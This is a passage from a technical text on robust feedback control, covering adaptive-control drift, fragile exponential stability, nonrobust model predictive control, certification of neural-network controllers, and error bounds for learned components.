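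Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such excitation helps but denied that it is always enough. The high-frequency signals that destabilised their loop also count as excitation by the usual measure. Suitable excitation makes the nominal system exponentially stable, so it tolerates some error, but they warned that the amount may be extremely small. Åström's diagnosis explains the drift better, but Rohrs and colleagues were right that the published proofs gave no guarantee against it. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, but calls practitioners' distrust of the technology warranted.

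Two simple modifications stop the drift:

- A dead zone switches off adaptation while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and D = 3, the drift in the example stops at k_y = −4.5. It stops before −17 for any D up to about 10.
- Leakage pulls each parameter back towards zero, or towards a prior guess. Adding −0.01k_y to the adaptation law makes k_y settle near −5.8 when D = 3, and keeps it above −17 for any D up to about 14.

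Dead zones and leakage both give a bound that grows with the disturbance, within a calculable region. They also weaken the nominal result, because a dead zone leaves errors below its threshold uncorrected and leakage pulls the parameters away from their correct values even without a disturbance. The bound therefore stays above zero when the disturbance is zero, as in practical ISS.

A third modification, projection, confines the parameters to a chosen set. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a sufficiently smooth version of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins as a much later milestone for adaptive control than the first modifications.

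None of this replaces missing information. Parameter estimates that drift while excitation is low can cause a sudden burst of large errors later. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) derives a lower bound on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation algorithms when excitation is insufficient and perturbations are present.

### Exponential stability without robustness

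Adaptive systems are complicated, so one might blame their fragility on weak nominal stability. But even global exponential stability, where every trajectory shrinks at least as fast as a fixed multiple of e^(−t), is not enough. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, give the system

x₁' = g(x₁x₂) x₁

x₂' = −2x₂ + d.

The function g is continuous and lies between −1 and 1. It equals −1 except when x₁x₂ is between 1/2 and 3/2, and it reaches +1 when x₁x₂ = 1. So x₁ decays outside a thin band around the curve x₁x₂ = 1 but can grow inside it.

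Without a disturbance, the product x₁x₂ keeps shrinking and crosses the band in at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 time units. In that time x₁ can grow by at most a factor of 3, and it decays before and after the crossing, so |x(t)| ≤ 9e^(−t)|x(0)|.

If the system starts at x₁ = 1,000 and x₂ = 0.001 with the disturbance d = 0.001e^(−t), then x₂ = 0.001e^(−t), the product x₁x₂ stays at 1, and x₁ = 1,000e^t. The state goes to infinity even though the disturbance is tiny and decays exponentially. An arbitrarily small disturbance can do this if the state starts far enough out.

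The disturbance d could also be the output of another exponentially stable system, z' = −z. Engineers often build such cascades when they connect a state observer to a controller, because the estimation error of a good observer also decays exponentially. Teel and Hespanha therefore warn that proving the observer and the controller stable separately does not prove that the combination is stable.

The cause is the steepness of the equations far from the origin. At x₁ = 1,000, changing x₂ by 0.0005 turns full-speed decay into full-speed growth, and the required change shrinks as x₁ grows. This cannot happen if the right-hand side of the driven system has a finite Lipschitz constant over the whole state space. In that case, a cascade of exponentially stable systems connected by addition is exponentially stable. The example doesn't contradict the local ISS bound that every asymptotically stable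 equilibrium has, which keeps the state small when it starts near the origin and the disturbance is small enough.

The same defect appears in the Lyapunov function V. A disturbance d can raise V at a rate of at most |∇V||d|. If |∇V| never exceeded a constant plus V, a disturbance of finite total size could raise V only by a finite amount. Teel and Hespanha conclude that no suitable V for their system satisfies this condition.

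Simulation may not reveal the problem. Astolfi (2007), in *A Remark on an Example By Teel–Hespanha With Applications to Cascaded Systems*, argues that the unstable behaviour may be nongeneric, meaning that almost all starting points and disturbances avoid it. In the example, g reaches +1 only at a single value, so a rounding error can push the state off the growing trajectory. But Teel and Hespanha also use a g that equals +1 for every product between 1 and 2. With that g, a small change in the starting point or the disturbance still leaves a diverging trajectory, although a random test would rarely find one.

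### Predictive control with zero robustness

At every step, model predictive control (MPC) plans an optimal sequence of inputs over a fixed horizon from the current state, then applies only the first input. The usual stability proof uses the objective value of the best plan as a Lyapunov function, because that value falls at every step under the nominal model.

*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) showed that arbitrarily small disturbances can destabilize a control loop that is stable without them. An earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003), gives two possible causes: limits on the state, and short horizons combined with a requirement on the final state.

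A small system with the second ingredient shows how it happens:

x₁⁺ = (1 − u) x₁

x₂⁺ = |x| u, with u between 0 and 1.

The superscript + marks the next step, and |x| is the distance from the origin. The controller minimises the sum of |x|² along a plan that must end exactly at the origin after two steps. If x₁ is not zero, the only such plan is u = 1 and then u = 0, which moves the state first to (0, |x|) and then to the origin. If x₁ is zero, the best first input is u = 0, which moves the state to the origin in one step. Under the nominal model, every state therefore reaches the origin within two steps.

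If a disturbance adds a tiny amount ε to x₁ after every step, the state (0, |x|) becomes (ε, |x|). The controller then applies u = 1 again, which returns the state to (0, |x|), slightly farther from the origin. The state therefore never approaches the origin, however small ε is.

This happens because the cost of the best plan is 1 at (0, 1) but slightly more than 2 at (ε, 1). Each step lowers the cost by about 1, and the disturbance immediately raises it by as much.

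Planning over three steps repairs this example. The controller can then first remove x₂, at little cost, and deal with the small x₁ afterwards. The optimal cost becomes

|x|² + 2x₁²|x|²/(x₁² + |x|²),

which has no jump. Under the same disturbance, the state settles about 2.5ε from the origin, so the controller now has a graded guarantee with a linear gain.

A more general repair relaxes the requirement on the final state, so that the plan may end anywhere in a small region around the target. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives the proof in lecture slides:

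1. After one step, take what remains of the old plan and complete it with a known safe input. Under the nominal model, this plan costs less than the old one by at least α(|x|).
2. A disturbance of size |d| shifts the starting state. For a fixed sequence of inputs, the cost depends continuously on that state, so it rises by at most σ(|d|).
3. If the shifted plan still ends in the target region, the best new plan costs no more. The optimal cost therefore changes by at most −α(|x|) + σ(|d|), which is the ISS-Lyapunov inequality.

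The proof's third step fails in the two-step example because, once ε has moved the state, the rest of the old plan no longer ends exactly at the origin. Limits on the state can cause the same failure if the disturbed plan violates them.

Continuity of the optimal cost is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and Rawlings's proof doesn't require it. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study a system whose two states change by u and u³. With a three-step horizon, the optimal cost jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9. But after one move the nominal state always lies in a set away from this curve, and the gap widens with distance from the origin. The jumps near the origin are too small to do harm, so the loop is robust. An engineer who finds a discontinuity should therefore check whether a disturbance can repeatedly push the state across it.

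*Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) states that its first stability result, for a predictive controller that also learns, holds only without noise, disturbances and parameter errors. It then proves a robust version that accounts for all three through the prediction error they cause, and this version holds even if the control law is discontinuous.

### A checklist of tests

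1. **Perturb the gain in both directions, then add delay.** Test each input and each output. Doyle's loop with q = σ = 60 tolerates a delay of 0.30 seconds but not a gain increase of 1%, so a delay test alone would pass it.

2. **Perturb several channels together.** Compute the multi-loop disk margin or the structured singular value, because single-channel tests miss failures like the spinning satellite's.

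3. **Shrink the disturbance and see whether the deviation shrinks too.** With the two-step predictive controller it does not. If the controller adapts, a disturbance ten times smaller may need a run a hundred times longer to expose the drift.

4. **Record the internal parameters as well as the output.** A parameter that keeps moving after the output has settled is a warning. So is a large response to a constant sensor offset.

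5. **Search for the worst case with an optimiser.** Let it choose the starting state, the disturbance over time and the model error together, and include states far from the target. In Teel and Hespanha's system with x₁ = 1,000, a value of x₂ drawn at random between −1 and 1 falls in the dangerous band once in 2,000 tries, and the disturbance must then keep it there. As with the search for a lower bound on mu, finding no failure proves nothing.

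6. **Check the continuity of the control law and its certificate.** Evaluate both at pairs of neighbouring states, especially near constraints and where the controller changes its plan. If the Lyapunov function jumps, compare the jump with the decrease that the proof promises per step. If it is continuous, find out how fast its slope grows and over what region the equations have a finite Lipschitz constant. The guarantee should claim no larger region than that.

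## Certifying a neural-network controller

A neural network can pass every test on that checklist and still fail in an untested case. It may have thousands of weights, and its response can change from one state to the next, so a proof has to cover all states in a region at once.

To certify a neural-network controller, an engineer can either train the network by any method and then try to prove a bound for the resulting closed loop, or restrict training to controllers for which a proof exists. Checking after training suits a network that already exists, or one whose training software cannot handle constraints, but a failed check doesn't show how to repair the network. Constrained training suits cases where a regulator or customer has fixed the margin in advance. It always produces a certified controller, but it adds an optimisation problem to the training steps.

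Deciding whether a loop with a neural-network controller is asymptotically stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network has a single neuron (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*). No fast method can therefore settle every case, so practical methods either find a proof or leave the question open.

### Linearising the network at its equilibrium

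The check that needs the least computation treats the network as linear near the equilibrium. Training software can already compute the slope of each network output with respect to each input. Combining those slopes with the linearised plant gives a linear loop, and all the margins from the earlier sections apply to it.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for 27 networks that fly a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. They had trained the networks to imitate 200,000 optimal manoeuvres. All 27 loops are stable at hover, but the delay that destabilises them ranges from 0.022 to 0.140 seconds. Four of the networks show how little the quality of the imitation reveals about this margin:

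| Hidden layers × neurons | Mean imitation error | Delay that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.0303 | 0.140 s |
| 3 × 100 | 0.0072 | 0.022 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.0064 | 0.091 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0.0060 | 0.024 s |

The three networks with one hidden layer imitate the optimal controller worst and tolerate the most delay. Choosing among the 27 networks by training error alone would have given a loop with a much smaller delay margin. The calculation is quick enough to run on every candidate, but its result holds only for small deviations, and it doesn't show how small they have to be.

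### Replacing each activation by an inequality

A network alternates between multiplying by weights, which is linear, and applying an activation function to each neuron. Common activations such as tanh and ReLU (which outputs the larger of zero and its input) never slope downwards and never rise more steeply than 1. So if two inputs to a neuron differ by δv, its outputs differ by some δz between 0 and δv, and

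δz (δv − δz) ≥ 0.

This quadratic inequality can replace the activation in a proof. Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x), where φ is any such activation and x⁺ is the next state. If two trajectories are δx apart, then

(δx⁺)² = (0.5δx − δz)² = 0.25δx² − δz(δx − δz) ≤ 0.25δx².

The distance at least halves at every step, whatever φ is, so an outside disturbance added to the state has a gain of at most 2.

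With many neurons, software has to find the proof. Let d be the disturbance and e the output whose size matters.

1. Write the inequality for every neuron, multiply each by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and add them up.

2. Choose a quadratic Lyapunov function V of the difference between two trajectories, and require

   V(δx⁺) − V(δx) + |δe|² − γ|δd|² + Σ λᵢ δzᵢ(δvᵢ − δzᵢ) ≤ 0

   for all values of δx, δd and the δzᵢ, as if they were independent.

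3. The sum over neurons is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Adding up the steps of a trajectory then shows that the energy of δe is at most γ times the energy of δd, plus a term set by the two starting states. The gain is at most √γ.

The left side of the inequality in step 2 is a quadratic form, so the inequality holds exactly when the form's matrix has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix depends linearly on γ, the λᵢ and the coefficients of V. Finding the smallest γ is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. Model errors enter in the same way, each with its own quadratic inequality.

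The proof covers every function that satisfies the inequalities, so its guarantee can be weaker than what the actual network achieves. Detailleur and colleagues avoid this for ReLU. For an input v, the ReLU output is the only number z that satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0, so these conditions describe the network exactly. However, they have to search over polynomials instead of a single matrix.

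### Certifying a limited region

Many networks cannot have a global certificate, and the thermostat with a limited heating unit shows why. Suppose its controller is a single neuron, u = −0.5 tanh(x/5). Each minute, it removes about a tenth of a small deviation, but it can never change the temperature by more than 0.5 degrees per minute. So, as before, it cannot counteract a steady draught of 0.6 degrees per minute.

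A bound exists within a region. If |x| is at most X, the unit removes at least the fraction c = 0.5 tanh(X/5)/X of the deviation, so

|x⁺| ≤ (1 − c)|x| + |w|.

The long-run deviation is then at most max|w|/c, and the state never leaves the region if it starts there and max|w| ≤ cX.

| Region, degrees from the setting | Smallest fraction removed | Gain | Largest disturbance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
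| 1 | 0.099 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 13.1 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 20.7 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 50 | 0.50 |

A larger region covers larger disturbances but has a weaker bound, so it is worth computing several regions and using the smallest one that covers the expected disturbance.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak developed the general method. According to *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it combines inequalities for model errors with activation bounds that hold only in a region. It yields an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop converges for every model error in a stated set. Ma and colleagues extend the method to controllers that receive a new measurement only when the state has changed enough.

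A local stability proof needs more than a positive function that decreases at every step, as Detailleur and colleagues show with the system x⁺ = 2x. On the region |x| ≤ 1/2, the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is positive and falls by at least x² at every step, yet the state doubles each time. V falls because it peaks at the equilibrium and decreases as the state moves away. A valid proof also needs a level γ such that the equilibrium has V below γ and every state with V ≤ γ lies inside the region. No such level exists in this example.

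Some plants can be certified without optimisation. In a positive system, such as a network of tanks, the states can never become negative. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, show that in such a system, the worst case for a neural network within given bounds is the upper bound. Replacing the neural network with that bound leaves a linear system with an explicit stability margin. For x' = −3x + φ(x) with φ between 0 and 2x, the worst case is x' = −x, so the system stays stable if the coefficient −3 is off by less than 1.

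### What the Lipschitz constant leaves out

The number of inequalities grows with the number of neurons. A much smaller test uses only the network's Lipschitz constant. By the small-gain condition, the loop is stable if this constant times the gain of everything else in the loop is below 1.

The loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x) fails this test, although the distance between any two of its trajectories at least halves at every step. The activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the rest of the loop has a gain of 2. The test has to cover every function with the same Lipschitz constant, including −x, which would make the loop x⁺ = 1.5x, which is unstable.

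The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, and a loose estimate further weakens the guarantee. Suppose a network feeds x to two identical neurons and subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero, so the true constant is 0. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives an estimate of 2. Combining the quadratic inequalities of the two neurons gives an estimate of 1, because the inequalities don't account for the neurons being identical.

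Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, found a test between the two extremes. They summarise the inside of the network by one quadratic inequality between its input and output. The Lipschitz constant gives one such inequality, but theirs has matrices in place of the single number, so it can be tight in the directions that matter to the plant. Their procedure has three steps:

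1. Fix the part of the summary that concerns the network's input, and process all layers but the last with a fast algorithm for Lipschitz bounds.
2. Optimise the rest of the summary together with the plant's Lyapunov function.
3. If that yields no proof, adjust the part fixed in step 1 and repeat, for up to ten rounds.

The size of the main program depends on the plant and the network's last two layers, not on the network's depth. If the procedure finds no proof, the result is "unknown", because the full program might still succeed.

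One example is a 12 kg spacecraft docking with another. A conventional linear controller and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons control it together, and the gain of each of its two thrust channels may be wrong by up to 5%. The other example is a synthetic plant with one state, controlled using a network with layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the best gain certified by each type of test on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

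| Loop | Full program | Reduced program | Lipschitz constant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| Synthetic, 60 layers | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| Synthetic, 80 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Synthetic, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |

In the docking example, the Lipschitz test overstates the full program's bound by 56% and the reduced program by 7%. At 5,000 layers, even the most accurate Lipschitz algorithm ran out of memory, so both remaining figures rely on less accurate ones. Few controllers are nearly that deep, and the full program handled 3,000 neurons in the 60-layer case, so it is the natural first choice for an ordinary controller.

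Under the docking bound, a thrust disturbance with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 newtons makes the spacecraft's state differ from that of an undisturbed flight by at most 0.115 in the long run. The norm combines metres and metres per second. Wang and colleagues chose an undisturbed flight for comparison because a network's bias terms can shift the equilibrium or remove it. The model sets no limit on thrust, so the bound holds only while the thrusters can deliver the commanded force.

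### Learning a Lyapunov function with the controller

The methods so far work best for a linear plant with a network attached, and they usually search for a quadratic V. If the plant is strongly nonlinear, a second network can represent V and be trained alongside the controller. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) does this by alternating repeatedly between training and checking.

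1. They subtract each network's output at the equilibrium, so that the control correction and V are exactly zero there. They then train V to resemble a simple quadratic, as a starting point.

2. They train both networks on sampled states x. The loss penalises any state where V is below ε|x|² or falls more slowly than ε|x|².

3. A search algorithm looks for states that violate these conditions and adds them to the training data.

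4. When the search finds none, a solver called dReal tries to prove the conditions everywhere. It divides the region into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on V and its rate of change over each box. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the box and tries again. A box that stays undecided at the smallest allowed size goes back to step 3 as a source of new training states.

The number of boxes in this check can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the examples of Hu and colleagues have only three states and 80 neurons per network. The check also fails at the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are both zero. The bounds for any box that touches this point include zero, so the solver cannot confirm that V is strictly falling there, however small the box is.

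Hu and colleagues therefore treat a small ball around the equilibrium separately. Inside the ball they linearise the loop, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part, and calculate how far from the equilibrium this function still outweighs the curvature of the equations. In their magnetic levitation example, the ball has radius 0.04 and the linear argument works up to 0.0617. However, they estimate the curvature from densely spaced samples instead of proving a bound on it. The magnetic levitation proof fails if the true curvature is more than about 1.5 times the largest sampled value. In their other example, a chaotic system of three equations, the proof fails only if the true curvature is more than about eight times the largest sampled value.

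This kind of certificate proves stability, but the graded guarantee it gives can be very weak. In the chaotic example, ε is 0.01 and the training of V starts from 3|x|², whose slope is 6|x|. If V keeps roughly this shape, a disturbance of size |d| can raise it at a rate of up to 6|x||d|. The certificate then ensures that V falls only where |x| exceeds 600|d|, so it does not rule out a disturbance of 0.001 holding the state 0.6 from the equilibrium, in a region that extends only 1 in each direction. The real deviation is probably far smaller, since the slowest part of the linearised loop decays at a rate of 2.7. To prove a tighter bound, the designer should include the disturbance in the inequality that the solver checks, or at least verify the condition with the largest ε for which it holds.

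Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, build some tolerance for model error into what the networks learn. Their networks learn an energy function V and a bound on how fast any control input can raise it, and the controller follows from that bound by a formula. For the plant x' = ax + u with V = x²/2, one possible bound is

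V' ≤ 1.5x² + 2xu + 0.5u²,

which holds for every a up to 1. The formula gives u = −2x, and the bound then becomes V' ≤ −0.5x². The same controller stabilises every plant that satisfies the inequality, including nonlinear ones. To use this as a guarantee, an engineer still has to show that the real plant satisfies it.

### When the certificate fails on a small set

A solver may prove that V decreases nearly everywhere but leave a few boxes undecided. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on where those boxes are.

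If the states where V has not been shown to decrease lie near the edge of the region, the engineer can limit the guarantee to a smaller level set of V that excludes them. If they surround the equilibrium, V still decreases outside them, so the state ends up inside the smallest level set that contains them, provided that this set lies within the verified region. The bound on the state then stays above zero even without a disturbance, as in practical ISS.

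Undecided boxes in between are harder, because V might rise whenever the state passes through them. Liu and Liberzon prove in *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs* that the system can still be exponentially stable if the state always leaves the region covered by such boxes quickly enough. V is falling at the guaranteed rate when the state enters that region and again when it leaves. If V's rate of change can vary only at a limited speed, V has little time to rise in between, so it is lower at the end of a short enough visit than at the start.

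In the example, the state spirals towards the origin, but the pull towards the origin weakens inside a disk of radius 0.1 centred 0.8 from the origin, and it reverses near the disk's centre. The rotation carries the state out of the disk within about 0.125 time units. This is under the theorem's limit of 0.131, so the theorem guarantees input-to-state stability with a linear gain of 10, which ordinary Lyapunov theory cannot establish with the same V.

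The example passes by only 5%. Bounding the length of visits to the bad set is a separate problem, and Liu and Liberzon know of no systematic method for it. It is easy if some coordinate moves at a known minimum speed throughout the set, because the state must then leave within a fixed time. Otherwise, it is usually better to return the undecided boxes to the training data and try again.

### Training with a guaranteed disk margin

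Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, build the requirement into reinforcement learning. Their controller is a small recurrent network with two internal states and 16 tanh neurons, and every version that they keep must have a certified disk margin of at least 0.353. This margin guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase errors of up to 20°. Each round of training goes as follows:

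1. An ordinary reinforcement learning step changes the weights to increase the reward.

2. A semidefinite program, built from quadratic inequalities for the neurons and for the gain and phase errors, looks for a proof that the new controller has the required margin. If it finds one, the controller stands and the next round begins.

3. If it finds none, the algorithm moves the weights to a nearby controller that has a proof.

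The third step is the difficult one because the condition multiplies the controller's weights by the unknowns of the proof, so searching for both at once is not a convex problem. A change of variables makes it convex if the multipliers for the gain and phase errors stay fixed. The algorithm solves this convex problem to find a workable proof. It then keeps the main parts of that proof and finds the controller closest to the one from step 1 that satisfies the condition. The multipliers can change in later rounds, whenever step 2 succeeds.

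The task was to steady a flexible rod on a cart by pushing the cart. The reward was higher for smaller deviations and less control effort, up to a maximum of 4,000.

| Controller | Certified disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks without the constraint | none | about 3,000 |
| Neural network with the constraint | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the constraint | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

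The constraint reduced the network's reward by a quarter, but the network still received 50% more reward than a linear controller with the same margin. Robustness itself accounts for some of this loss. The rest may come from the conservative proof, which also covers nonlinear and time-varying errors, or from training, which needed a lower learning rate to remain stable. Each result is an average over only three runs.

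Junnarkar and colleagues computed the certified margin for a rigid rod but trained and tested the controller in simulation on a flexible one, to demonstrate designing with a simpler model. The margin would carry over if the flexible rod differed from the rigid one by no more than the disk allows, but the difference is larger than that. When the cart is pushed, the tip of the flexible rod first moves backwards. By their equations, its response at high frequencies is about −0.13 times that of the rigid rod, and the disk allows no factor below 0.70.

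The proof therefore doesn't cover the flexible rod. The loop may well be stable anyway, since a controller has little influence at frequencies where the loop response is small, and the high rewards in simulation suggest that it is. To prove stability, one could use the flexible model in the semidefinite program, adding two plant states, or keep the rigid model and replace the constant disk with a weight that grows with frequency, as in H-infinity analysis.

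The simulation also limits the force to 20 newtons, but the proof assumes no limit. Saturation acts like a drop in gain, which the margin covers down to a factor of 0.70. The guarantee for the rigid rod therefore holds as long as the controller never commands more than about 28.6 newtons.

### Controllers that are stable for every choice of weights

Projection would be unnecessary if every setting of the weights gave a stable loop. The formula K = Q/(1 − PQ) from H-infinity design achieves this for a stable plant. The controller runs the nominal model P alongside the plant, subtracts the model's output from the measurement, and feeds the difference r to Q. If the model is exact, r contains only the outside disturbance, regardless of Q's output. Q is then outside any feedback loop, so it can be any stable system, including a neural network.

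That leaves the problem of keeping a recurrent network stable during training, and a suitable choice of parameters solves it. For example, take a unit with internal state s and

s⁺ = 0.9 tanh(θ) tanh(s) + r.

The training algorithm can set θ to any number, but the coefficient of tanh(s) always stays below 0.9 in magnitude. The effect of past inputs therefore fades, and the gain from r to s is at most 10. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this idea to many units. Junnarkar and colleagues cite several methods that train controllers with a stability guarantee, including one for linear plants in *Learning Over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2023).

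"Stable by construction" refers to the nominal model. If the real plant differs from P, the remainder also contains the model's error, which depends on the control signal, and Q is back inside a loop. Suppose Q has a gain of at most g and the difference between the real plant and the model has a gain of at most e. The small-gain condition then gives

size of r ≤ (size of the disturbance) / (1 − ge), if ge is below 1.

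With Q as the unit above and g = 10, the loop tolerates any model error with a gain below 0.1. If training doesn't limit g, it can produce a controller that is stable when the model is exact but tolerates almost no error, as with the LQG controllers. So the parameterisation should limit the gain of Q as well as keep it stable.

The papers on these methods report numerical experiments. On hardware, engineers could still measure the disk margin of the network's loop near one operating point with the same sine-wave test they use for any other controller.

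### Robustness in trials

Designers who use reinforcement learning more often aim for robustness without proving it. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for methods that learn a controller without a model. Designers randomise the simulator, giving each training run a different mass, delay or actuator gain, or they train an adversary that chooses disturbances to lower the reward. Random actuator gains improved the margins of learned controllers in Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments.

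If a finished controller passes all of N independent random trials, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in N cases, so after 1,000 such trials the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the trials.

Random trials can miss the spinning satellite's instability. If both actuator gains vary independently and uniformly within 10% of their nominal values, only about one pair in 40,000 makes the loop unstable. Ten thousand random trials would have a nearly 80% chance of missing every such pair, whereas computing the structured singular value finds the destabilizing combination directly.

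An adversary is more likely to find such a case because it searches for failures. But its search can get stuck at a local optimum, and an adversary trained against earlier versions of the controller may have no effective attack on the final one. The worst failure it finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case, just as the search for a destabilising error in mu analysis gives only a lower bound on mu.

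Trials can use a detailed simulator, with friction, contact and saturation, for which no solver could find a proof. They also help to judge a certificate. If an adversary in the docking problem found a thrust disturbance that the loop amplifies by 1.1, the true worst case would lie between 1.1 and the certified 1.15, so a better proof could tighten the bound only slightly. If the largest amplification it found were 0.3, either the certificate would be very pessimistic or the search too weak, and the engineer would have to improve one of them to find out which.

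## Turning the errors of learned models, perception and imitation into a bounded disturbance

The docking spacecraft's certified gain of 1.15 limits its deviation only if the maximum thrust disturbance is known. When part of a control loop is learned, much of the disturbance comes from that part's errors. A model fitted to data predicts slightly wrong motion, a network misreads a camera image, or a controller trained on demonstrations gives a command the demonstrator would not have given.

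We can write each mistake as a signal that enters the loop. If the real system is f and the learned model is f̂, then

x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + w, with w = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

We can model a camera as a sensor with output y = Cx + e, where Cx is the correct measurement and e is the error. Similarly, we can model an imitating controller as the expert's controller plus an error, u = π*(x) + e. Any gain from the earlier sections then turns a bound on w or e into a bound on the deviation. The hard part is finding an error bound that holds at every state the closed loop reaches.

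### Where error bounds come from

One kind of bound combines the error at the training points with a limit on how fast the error can change between them. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) applies it to camera-based perception. If the error is at most R₀ at a training point and its slope around that point is at most S, then the error at distance r from the point is at most R₀ + Sr.

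They estimate S by sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest slope Ŝ that they observe. Since the samples can miss the steepest place, the bound includes a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ.

Here every point lies within ε of a sample, the steepest slope occurs at least τ from the training point, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the error. With Ŝ = 0.08, L = 0.2 and ε a tenth of τ, the slope is at most 0.108. A finite set of samples cannot establish L or τ, so both are assumptions. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of states, so ten per direction means 100 samples for two states and a million for six.

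A Gaussian process gives a confidence band instead. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution, then uses the data to narrow that distribution. Schoellig and colleagues say the designer has to supply a prior mean, a noise model and a kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at nearby points are correlated. With a fixed kernel, the width of the band depends on where the measurements are taken but not on their values, so a surprising measurement doesn't widen it.

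A wrong kernel can therefore make the band far too narrow. Suppose the function is measured exactly at one point, and the assumed kernel is a bell curve ten times wider than the true one. At a tenth of the assumed width from that point, the band of two standard deviations extends 0.2 prior standard deviations either way. The typical error there is about 0.9 prior standard deviations, so a band that should contain the truth 95% of the time contains it only about 18% of the time.

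Conformal prediction can bound the error of any learned component without a slope or a kernel. The designer computes the error on each case in a data set held out from training, then sorts the errors. With 99 held-out cases, the next error is at most the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95%. A 99.9% bound needs at least 999 cases. The method assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

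Successive steps of a control loop violate this assumption because each state depends on the one before. The usual remedy is to hold out whole runs and record the largest error in each. With 99 held-out runs, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error throughout the next run with 95% probability, provided the same controller produced all the runs under the same conditions.

### The consistent radius

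A bound of the form R₀ + Sr applies only while the system stays within r of the training data, and whether it stays there depends on the error. Take the loop

x⁺ = 0.75x + e,

where x is the distance from the training data. Its gain from e to x is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4. Suppose that the error is at most 0.05 + 0.1r while |x| is at most r. The state then stays within r if

4 × (0.05 + 0.1r) ≤ r,

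and the smallest solution is r = 0.33.

Like the small-gain argument, this one isn't circular, because each state depends only on earlier errors. A loop that starts at zero therefore stays within the radius.

With a slope of 0.3, the condition becomes 0.2 + 1.2r ≤ r, which no positive r satisfies. In general, the radius is gR₀/(1 − gS), where g is the gain and S is the slope, so a solution exists only if gS is below 1. This requirement is the small-gain condition, with the learned component's error as one of the two parts of the feedback loop.

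| Slope S | Gain × slope | Consistent radius | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | none | no bound |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | none | no bound |

The radius also has to lie inside the region where the slope bound holds. If the designer checked the bound only out to a radius of 0.5, the rows with slopes of 0.20 and 0.24 provide no guarantee.

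When the error grows faster than linearly with distance r from the data, the guarantee fails abruptly past a threshold. If the error is 0.05 + 0.1r + 0.1r², every radius between 0.5 and 1 is consistent. A loop that starts within 0.5 of the data stays there, but a disturbance that pushes it past 1 can make it diverge. If the constant part of the error rises from 0.05 to just over 0.056, no radius is consistent.

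Dean and colleagues prove the general version for linear systems with a learned sensor. Their condition also allows for a planned path that leaves the training data by up to ν:

g ≤ (1 − ν/r) / (S + R₀/r).

In the example with slope 0.1, a planned deviation of 0.1 raises the consistent radius from 0.33 to 0.5. (Their printed formula for the largest error omits a factor of S on the planned deviation. It should be (Sν + R₀)/(1 − gS), or 0.1 here.)

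Small-gain arguments are often conservative, but this one can be exact. In the loop above, an error of 0.05 + 0.3x gives x⁺ = 1.05x + 0.05, so x grows without limit. According to Dean and colleagues, in loops where a constant error is the worst case, some error function with slope 1/g destabilises the equilibrium. For such loops, no proof can allow a larger slope unless it uses more knowledge of the error.

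### The cost of trusting a learned linear model

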